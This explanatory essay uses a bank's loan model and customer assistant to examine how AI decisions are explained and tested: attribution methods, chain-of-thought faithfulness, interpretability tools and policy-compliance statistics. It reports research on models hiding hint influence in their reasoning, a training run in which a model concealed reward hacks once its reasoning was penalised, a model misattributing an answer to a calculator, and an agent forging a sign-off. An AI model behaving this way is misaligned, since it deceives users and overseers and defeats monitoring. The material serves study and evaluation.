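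In the example, the bank worked out that debt contributed 0.30 by running the model on only two amounts of debt, the applicant's and the baseline's. If she owes €12,000 and the baseline is zero, the calculation contains no information about €11,000. A flexible model might even give a higher refusal probability at that amount, in which case paying off €1,000 because of the bank's explanation would make her more likely to be refused.

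In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a person starts with the set of models that, as far as she knows, the bank might be using, and learns the decision on her case. An explanation is informative if it lets her rule out models that the decision alone did not. When the set includes models of any complexity, common explanations rule out nothing useful. When she knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, SHAP values are informative. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it "is already simple".

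If that is right, explanation methods are least dependable for the complex models that people invented them for. The bank can rely on them most when its model is simple enough that it could almost have read the model directly.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even an accurate explanation may not help the employee who reviews a refusal. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. When the model used only two inputs, participants who could see how it calculated prices were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much to look at.

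In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The experiments did not involve loan officers, who have more training and more to lose, so the results may not fully apply to them. A bank that relies on its reviewers to catch errors should still test for this effect by adding applications with known mistakes to their work and comparing reviewers who see explanations with those who do not.

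The applicant faces a harder task than the reviewer. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanations give her weak grounds for overturning a refusal. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This defies common sense, so the model is probably wrong about somebody with a similar application, but it could still be right about her.

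To find better grounds, they separate what the bank should do from what it does. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with her characteristics *x* repays, and τ the lowest probability the bank accepts. Then

the bank should lend if p(x) > τ

the bank does lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* the information on file. She can attack the refusal at several points:

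- The file may be wrong. If it lists a loan that she repaid last year and the model approves her once the bank corrects this, the refusal has no basis.
- The model's estimate may be arbitrary. The bank could have trained other models on the same data that were just as accurate overall, and some of them might have approved her.
- The inputs may leave out something decisive, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job.

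Shapley values and counterfactuals don't show any of this directly, though a large share for "existing loans" might prompt her to check that entry. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. The most practical is probably the right to see and correct their own data. Getting the bank to share the results of models it chose not to use would be much harder.

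Górski argues that banks should go beyond technical explanation and justify a refusal under legal, procedural and social norms. He uses the term "regulatory fiction" for a list of weights that satisfies the law but is meaningless to the consumer. An applicant would find it more useful to read that her repayments would exceed what the bank considers affordable, and why the bank set the limit there. However, an employee could write an acceptable justification for a refusal that resulted from other factors in the model. The bank therefore needs to know which factors determined the model's output before it defends the refusal.

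### What each method is good for

Defenders of these methods can accept most of the criticism and still use them, provided that they ask less of them.

A counterfactual is the easiest explanation to check. The bank can run the changed application through the model and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the counterfactual is true of that version of the model, however complicated the model is, and the impossibility results do not affect it. A counterfactual also gives the applicant a kind of information that the CJEU specifically mentioned, but it does not show that the original refusal was right.

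Shapley values reliably show how the gap between a stated baseline and one output divides under Shapley's rules, as long as the bank calculates them exactly or uses a large enough sample. This is more useful to the bank's analysts than to its customers. If the postcode accounts for the largest share of the gap in hundreds of refusals, an analyst has good reason to investigate, even if another method would have given a slightly different figure. The analyst can change the postcodes and rerun the applications to confirm the effect.

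Only a readable model lets the bank show exactly how the output was calculated, so nobody has to trust a separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful inputs, such as loan applications. The usual objection is that even a small loss of accuracy means more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. A readable model can also be unfair, because a scorecard can deduct points for a proxy for ethnicity even though everyone can see the rule.

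The bank can measure this trade-off on its own past loans. It should train the best scorecard it can alongside the complex model, then compare their errors on loans not used to train either, including loans to young applicants and others with short credit histories. If the scorecard does nearly as well, the bank has little reason to use the complex model. If the scorecard does much worse, the bank can keep the complex model and send each refused applicant the data the model used, a counterfactual that the bank has checked, and the name of someone authorized to reverse the decision.

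The loan model at least has a fixed list of inputs and a single number as its output. The assistant that writes to the same applicant has neither, and it responds to a request for its reasons by generating more text.

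## Explaining one answer of a language model

Suppose a customer writes to ask whether she can postpone one loan payment. The bank's assistant replies that she cannot, and adds that a debt counsellor might help. She never mentioned money trouble, so she wants to know why the assistant suggested a counsellor.

The request that produced the letter contained the bank's instructions, the customer's message, her customer file and the bank's policy on late payments. In the file, a branch employee had noted that she seemed worried about money. Nobody can tell from reading the note and the policy which of them influenced the letter. The note looks like the cause, but the policy also recommends counselling to anyone in difficulty.

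### Why shares for each input do not carry over

To calculate Shapley values for a letter, the bank would first have to choose what to measure, such as how often the assistant mentions counselling when it answers the same request many times.

The number of inputs is a bigger problem. A request of 2,000 tokens has 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of kept and deleted tokens, which is more than 600 digits long. Sampling reduces the number to test, but most combinations are not sensible text. If the software deletes "not" from the policy, or every third word of her message, the model's response to the altered text is poor evidence about the real letter.

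Treating each of the four texts as a single input leaves a manageable 16 combinations. But she could not tell from a 60% share for "customer file" which entry in the file mattered or how. The combinations that omit her message would also give the model nothing to reply to.

The model writes the letter one token at a time, and each token also depends on the ones before it, so once the letter has begun with "Unfortunately", a refusal becomes much more likely. The choice of tokens is usually partly random as well. If 40% of the letters generated for this request mention counselling, chance is part of the reason that a particular letter does.

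### The model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is in plain language and concerns this particular letter, and for a proprietary model it is often the only account of the process a customer can get. However, Zhang and colleagues note that some hosted models, such as OpenAI's reasoning models and Google's Gemini, offer only a summary and keep the full reasoning hidden.

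The bank could instead ask the assistant why it mentioned counselling, but a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one internal path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for self-knowledge more systematically. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it after training on the same data, so they found no sign that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

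Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to explain it than reasoning written afterwards, because the model can use it when writing the answer. To test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer, researchers introduce a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The best-known experiment is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

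*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

Much of what looks like a big improvement on 2025 may come from the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The score also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when a judge model assessed whether the answer depended on the hint. It was 97.3% under a second procedure that accepted any matching keyword and used judge models only for unclear cases.

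Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that keeps only the finished letters would lose most of these mentions. Young did not test summaries, so it is unclear how many of the mentions a summary would keep.

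### Influences that arrive through a tool

The hint tests put the influence in the user's message. The bank's assistant, however, gets much of its information from tools that fetch files and emails, which is how it received the note about money worries.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models. Each model received questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The wording was the same whether the evidence appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

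They measured how often the answer followed the preference (*F*) and, among those answers, how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer (*M*). The rate of unrecorded tailoring is then

U = F × (1 − M)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records it for 60% of those, U = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one answer in five.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results, depending on the model. This is a problem for the bank because an employee's note in a customer file is raw material that reaches the model through a tool.

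Instructing the models to name every source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models but widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect the tailoring from the transcript. Given one answer that followed the evidence and one that did not, it would have rated the first as more tailored a little over 70% of the time. Adding the reasoning to the transcript raised this by at most two points, and for tool results the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

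These were questions of opinion, and a letter about a loan may leave less room for tailoring. A model can also follow a preference without recording this in its reasoning. *M* measures whether the reasoning contains such a record, and a missing record does not make the rest of the reasoning false.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises this objection to hint tests in general. A hint may change the reasoning steps, and those steps may then produce the answer, even if they never mention the hint. On this view, the reasoning is incomplete, which is less serious than being false. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. The paper's experiments used small models of three to eight billion parameters, but the argument does not depend on their size.

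The distinction may not matter much to the customer. If the reasoning cites the policy but leaves out the note, it is true but misleading, and she would not know to ask the bank to correct her file.

Reasoning can also contain steps that the answer did not need. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written calculation, correct it internally without writing the correction down, and still reach the right answer. One test is to plant an error in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies this test and relates the result to task difficulty. A model may be able to write the same routine letter without any reasoning, but it is more likely to need the written steps for a hard calculation.

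*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where a hint takes effect by generating the rest of the reasoning many times from different points. The hint might produce one obviously bad step, which a reader would have a fair chance of spotting, or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Because each of those sentences is reasonable, a reader would have almost no chance of noticing the bias.

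### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

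*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the reasoning would therefore have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

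To put the 61% in perspective, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% increase applies to their number. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. The model's vocabulary changed far more than its behaviour, which got worse.

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was very likely the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere, but the incentive would be the same wherever a developer scores the reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

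A bank that fine-tunes its own assistant can follow the same rule. It should penalise a letter that promises a loan, but not reasoning that only considers making the promise. With a proprietary model, the bank has to trust that the developer was equally careful, because it could not tell from the reasoning alone.

### Editing the request and running it again

The bank can run an experiment instead of relying on the model's account. It removes the employee's note from the file, generates the letter again several times, and counts how many of the new letters still mention counselling. This applies the counterfactual method from the loan decision to text, and it requires only API access.

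Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that finds and explains odd behaviour in a model's responses. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an AI agent looks through them for such behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

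In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, only one of 30 responses had the error. The parameter names had caused the error, and a programmer can act on that explanation without knowing Gemma's internals.

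A complete investigation cost $1–2 with Claude Opus as the agent, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. If the bank found that 24 of 30 letters mentioned counselling with the note in the file and 3 of 30 did without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank should then try a note of similar length about something harmless, to check whether any note would have this effect.

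The result would still describe a tendency, so it could not prove that the note caused this particular letter. The bank can also miss a cause if the note and a missed payment would each be enough to prompt the advice, because deleting either one alone would change nothing. Karvonen and colleagues think many of their agent's explanations are partly wrong or leave out something important, and they rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They also filtered out behaviour that shifted with trivial changes in wording, so the cases they kept were probably easier to explain than most.

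### Attribution graphs

With the weights, researchers can try to follow the computation itself. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model got from one prompt to one next token. To make one, the researchers:

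1. Train a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token's activation separately. The substitute uses features that people can often interpret, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million of them.
2. Run the prompt and add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also hold fixed the original's attention pattern, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. With these additions the output for this prompt is exactly the original's.
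3. Calculate how strongly each active feature drives each later one.
4. Prune the graph by removing the features and links that contribute little to the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
5. Read the texts that activate the remaining features, label the features and group similar ones together.
6. Change a group of features in the original model and watch whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

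The calculation in the third step is simple, because everything that would make it complicated is fixed:

effect of feature s on feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and the weight from it to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input.

In the example, the prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. Dallas was also linked directly to Austin, so the model had partly skipped the middle step. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model must have been using the state to find the capital,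 since an association between Dallas and Austin alone would not have produced "Sacramento".

A graph can also expose misleading reasoning. In another case, the researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and said they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote a plausible value for the cosine and arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to a cosine that would give 4.

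The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including these cases. Understanding a graph took them a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The bank's request has about 2,000 tokens, and each graph explains a single token of the letter. At three hours per graph, explaining a 20-token sentence about debt counselling would take 60 hours, assuming the method could handle such a long prompt and worked for every token.

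Because attention is held fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model took information from the employee's note rather than from the rest of the file, only what it did with that information. The missing explanation is a large part of what the customer wants to know, and Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to provide some of it.

Software for drawing these graphs is now public, and Google has published ready-made features for its Gemma 3 models. For most other open-weight models, the bank would have to train the substitute itself.

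The newer tools of 2026 mostly describe activations in words instead of using a graph. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation. Both save much of the labour, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they did not help explain ordinary behaviour. They gave an AI agent a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with either tool, or with a sparse autoencoder, than by reading the conversation alone. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better settings for the tools, but this made no difference.

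The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, which trace a model's circuits, but they suggest that finding such links may require this kind of tracing. They also excluded every method that alters the activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

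The same kinds of tools did help auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such behaviour tends to look out of place in the conversation, which makes it fairly easy to notice. In the bank's case, the likely cause is already visible in the request, among many other things.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

An assistant that looks up documents before answering leaves a more useful record. The bank's software searches the policies and the customer's file, then copies the relevant passages into the request. If the bank saves that request, it knows exactly what the model received, regardless of who trained it.

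The model may not have used all the text it was given. Many assistants add citations, but the model writes these too, and it can cite a policy that supports a claim even if it took the claim from training. The bank should check separately whether the cited passage supports the sentence and whether the model used the passage to write it. An employee can check the first by reading the passage. The bank can check the second by changing the passage in a test copy and generating the answer again. Suppose a letter gives a customer 14 days to appeal and cites the policy. The bank changes 14 to 21 in the copy and generates a new letter. If the new letter gives 21 days, the model is taking the number from the policy. If it still gives 14, the number is coming from somewhere else, even though the original policy supports it.

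The model may also ignore a source and use its own calculation instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a model received a wrong result from a calculator, disregarded it without telling the user, and presented the right answer as if it came from the calculator.

For a fully open model, the bank can also use a tool such as OLMoTrace to search the training data for text that matches the answer, though a match only suggests a possible source. Suppose the sentence about counselling also appears in a charity's leaflet. To establish that the leaflet was a cause, someone would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the letters changed. If thousands of other documents give the same advice, removing the leaflet would almost certainly change nothing, even though the documents together taught the model the phrase.

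A training passage can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. The model may have learned to recommend counselling from caring replies that never mention debt, which a search for the letter's words would not find. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated mathematically which training passages had most affected particular outputs, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The influence was spread over many passages, so most sentences probably have no single source. In the larger models, the influential passages were often related to the output in meaning rather than wording.

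### What the bank can tell the customer

If the assistant runs on a proprietary model, the bank can still give her a fairly good answer, provided that it kept the request. It might write:

> Our assistant wrote this letter using your message, your customer file and our policy on late payments. In that file, a branch employee had noted that you seemed worried about money. We generated the letter again 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. The advice about debt counselling appeared in 24 of the letters written with the note and 3 of those written without it, so the note probably led to the advice. You can ask us to correct or remove the note.

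Every sentence in the letter describes something the bank did or can look up. The letter doesn't describe what the model "thought", and it leaves out the reasoning summary. The bank could include the summary and describe it as text the model produced alongside the letter, but a customer would naturally take it for the reason. The bank also has to trust that the provider served the same model for the tests as for the original letter.

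With an open-weight model, the bank would send nearly the same letter, but with stronger evidence to support it. It can run the tests on the exact weights that generated the text she received, using their hash to confirm the match. If it recorded the random seed and the settings, and its serving software gives repeatable results, it can reproduce that text and check whether deleting the note changes it. It can also read the model's full reasoning for clues about what to test next.

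| What she might ask | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of my data did the assistant receive? | The bank's saved request shows this | The same |
| Which model wrote the letter? | The one the provider names | The file whose hash the bank recorded |
| What reasoning did it write down? | Often only a summary | The full text |
| Would the letter have been different without the note? | Probably, judging by repeated tests | The same, and perhaps a rerun of her own letter |
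| How did the model arrive at that sentence internally? | The bank cannot say | The bank can rarely say, even after many hours of work |

An employee can settle the separate question of whether the refusal was right by comparing the policy with her case, without studying the model.

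## Testing a model against an organisation's rules

The bank has to count violations to learn how often its assistant breaks a rule, because explaining why one letter mentioned debt counselling doesn't show this. To test the rule that the assistant must never promise a loan, for example, the bank has to decide what counts as a promise, write messages that might provoke one, collect and label the replies, and work out what the count implies for the letters it will send. Each step involves several defensible choices, and some of them can change the result as much as switching to another model would.

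### Deciding what counts as a breach

The rule seems clear until someone tries to apply it. A workable definition might be that a reply breaks the rule if a reasonable customer would conclude from it that the bank will grant a loan that no employee has approved. The bank then adds examples on both sides of the line:

| Reply | Breach? |
| --- | --- |
| "With your income, approval is a formality." | Yes |
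| "Your loan is approved", when the file contains an approval | No |
| "Your loan is approved", when the file contains no decision | Yes |
| "I can't promise anything, but you can safely sign the purchase contract." | Yes |
| "Most applicants with your income get a loan." | The bank has to decide |

The second and third replies have the same wording, so whoever labels them needs the customer's file as well as the letter. The bank should decide how to label the last case before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a definition that excludes its failures.

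*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, gives its judge model a similar list of policy breaches, such as skipping a required verification step or misstating a policy. The list also includes a warning not to invent disclosure duties that the policy does not impose. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft software that helps with this work. A language model drafts a list of behaviours and marks each as acceptable or not, and people correct the draft. The software then stores the result in a written specification, along with every other choice that affects the score.

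### When readers disagree about a rule

A poorly worded rule can still produce strange verdicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told models in an emergency to offer a disclaimer and generic advice. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models following this wording marked replies as breaches for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the rule was meant to prevent harm and the replies might have saved a life.

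Rules can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses over 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and being honest. Three judge models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, largely because they interpreted the principles differently. All five answers broke the spec in 9.7% of the cases where the models differed most, and in 0.7% of those where they differed least. When answers vary that much, at least one should normally be acceptable, so the spec itself was probably partly at fault.

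The bank could easily create such a conflict itself. If its style guide instructs the assistant to reassure anxious customers, that instruction conflicts with the rule on promises when a customer writes "please just tell me it will be fine". The bank can find these cases with little effort by giving the same hundred replies to several employees and judge models and reading the ones they disagree about. It should then rewrite the rule, or state which instruction takes priority, before testing on a larger scale.

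### Writing the test messages

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, describe a procedure that any organisation could copy:

1. For each rule, a language model writes ten ordinary messages, which ask for something permitted or something forbidden.
2. A model checks which rules each message touches and discards messages that miss their target.
3. Another model disguises the forbidden requests in six ways, for example as a hypothetical question or inside a long story.
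4. A model rewrites forbidden requests into permitted ones that only look forbidden.
5. A final check removes disguised messages that no longer fit their label.

For the bank, an ordinary forbidden message would be "Can you guarantee my loan?" A disguised one might be "Imagine you're the loan officer and write the letter I'll get on Friday." A permitted message that looks forbidden might be "My neighbour says you promised her a loan. How do I apply?" The bank needs permitted messages because an assistant that refused to discuss loans at all would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones.

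The test should also include pressure to break the rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), claims of urgency from employees cut compliance to nearly zero in every model when the agent's instructions did not require it to follow the rules. Under stricter instructions, one model followed the rules 96–100% of the time against eight other kinds of pressure but only 45–63% of the time against urgency. So the bank should include a test case with a customer who will lose a flat unless she has an answer by five o'clock.

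Test messages that each involve only one rule also miss many failures. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, labelled 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots. They report that 47.6% of the exchanges involved more than one policy, and that the chatbots made errors about three times as often in these. For example, "You've lost my documents twice. Will I at least get the loan?" is both a complaint and a request for a promise. An assistant could decline to promise anything but fail to pass the complaint to a person.

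A test of 5,000 messages can miss half the clauses in a lending manual, so tests against a long policy need a check on coverage. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) measures coverage as the share of a policy's items that have at least a chosen number of test tasks designed to violate them.

### Running the whole assistant

The bank should test the complete assistant, including its instructions, document search, tools and filters, because any of them can cause a breach. If the search returns last year's lending policy, even a reliable model may wrongly tell a customer that she qualifies for a loan. The test should use the same settings customers get, and copies of customer files so that it cannot send a real letter.

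A model will make some promises only after several messages, so someone has to play the customer in the test. Fogliato and colleagues used a language model to play the user when they tested whether GPT-5.5 deceives users, running 120 conversations of six turns each. GPT-5.5 complied in 82% of conversations when xAI's Grok 4.3 played the user, and in over 90% when GPT-5.5 also played the user. Rerunning the original set-up gave between 82% and 87%, so a three-point improvement after an update would give a bank little evidence that its model had become more compliant.

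Sending each message only once can also hide inconsistency. τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must satisfy a simulated customer and follow company policy, reports the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all of eight independent attempts.

Agents with tools can break rules without writing anything objectionable to the customer. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, Google's Gemma 4 26B lacked a required sign-off and tried to sign under the name of someone who could give it. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), τ-bench scores the final state of the company's database. The bank should similarly test its complaints rule by checking whether the complaint reached an employee's queue.

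### Labelling the replies

Employees who know the lending rules are the best people to label replies, but labelling 30,000 replies at a minute each would take 500 hours. Most organisations therefore use a judge model to label the bulk of the replies and people to label a sample.

The judge does better when the requirements for a reply are spelled out. For each message, Liu and colleagues write a "handling contract" that lists what the reply must contain and what it must avoid. For the customer with the lost documents, the reply must pass on the complaint and must not predict the loan decision. On 200 replies that people had also labelled, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels 80.5% of the time with the contract and 56.5% with the company's whole policy.

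Even with detailed instructions, the choice of judge can decide which model wins. Fogliato and colleagues had three judges score the same conversations from three models. The figures are the percentages each judge considered free of deception:

| Model under test | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
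| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus each ranked their own model first. This may be favouritism, or each model's behaviour may fit its judge's definition of deception. The two judges' totals for GPT-5.5 differed by only two points, even though they gave opposite labels to 26 of the 120 conversations. A bank comparing two suppliers should not use either supplier's model as the only judge, and should distrust any difference that disappears with a different judge.

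### From a count to a breach rate

Suppose the bank runs 300 independent tests, people label every reply correctly, and none contains a promise. The true breach rate *p* may still be above zero, because rare breaches can easily be absent from 300 replies. The chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

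If 300 tests find no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. At that rate, about one batch of 300 in every 20 would show no violations by chance. If the bank sends a million letters a year, a clean result is therefore compatible with about 10,000 unintended promises a year.

Finding a breach raises the bound, but not as much as one might expect:

| Breaches found | 300 tests | 3,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
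| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.026% |

The bank needs to set its threshold before the test and compare it with the upper bound on the failure rate, not the observed rate. The threshold cannot be zero, because no finite number of tests can show that a failure will never happen. If the bank could tolerate 100 mistaken promises in a million letters, it would need 30,000 tests without one. It might tolerate far fewer leaks of customer data. It should also set a separate limit for how often the assistant refuses legitimate questions.

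### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

These bounds assume correct labels. A judge model misses some breaches and flags some harmless replies. Its sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it lets through. The share of all replies it flags, *q*, is then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true breach rate gives

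p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. If the judge flags 5% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, then

p = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

Out of 10,000 replies, about 230 are breaches. The judge flags 207 of them but also flags 293 of the 9,770 harmless replies, so more than half of its 500 flags are wrong.

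When breaches are rare, the estimate is sensitive to the value used for the judge's specificity. If the specificity is really 96%, the estimated breach rate falls to 1.2%, and if it is 98%, the estimate rises to 3.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing.

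People have to label enough replies to estimate these figures precisely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Compared with labels on 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. If a bank tested its judge on such a small sample and the judge then flagged 5% of replies, the bank could not tell whether the assistant had broken the rule at all, because every flag could be a false alarm.

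For rare breaches, it is better to have employees review every reply the judge flags. This removes the false alarms but does not find the breaches the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents in commercial use that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but without human labels, that result put no upper limit on the true failure rate. If the bank knew that its judge caught only 20% of promises, 300 replies without a flag would give an upper bound of 5% on the rate of promises, instead of 1%.

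To measure the judge's sensitivity, the bank needs examples of real breaches, which a good assistant rarely produces. The bank can write some itself, but invented promises tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the judge may seem more sensitive than it is. Employees should therefore also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed.

### How well models follow company policies

Published benchmarks give very different impressions of how reliable current models are. Choi and colleagues invented eight organisations, including a financial company that may describe its products but must not give investment advice, and tested seven leading models of 2025 on 5,920 messages. The models handled at least 97% of ordinary permitted requests correctly. On average, they correctly handled only 13–40% of plainly forbidden requests and 3–20% of disguised ones.

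The scores are low partly because, to pass on a forbidden request, a model had to refuse explicitly as well as stay within the policy. A reply such as "A loan officer will decide, and here is how to apply" could count as a failure even though it might be what the bank wants. Still, many of the failures were real. On disguised requests, the open-weight models mostly complied. The proprietary ones more often stated a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content anyway, so a search for "I'm sorry, I can't" would have marked many of these breaches as passes.

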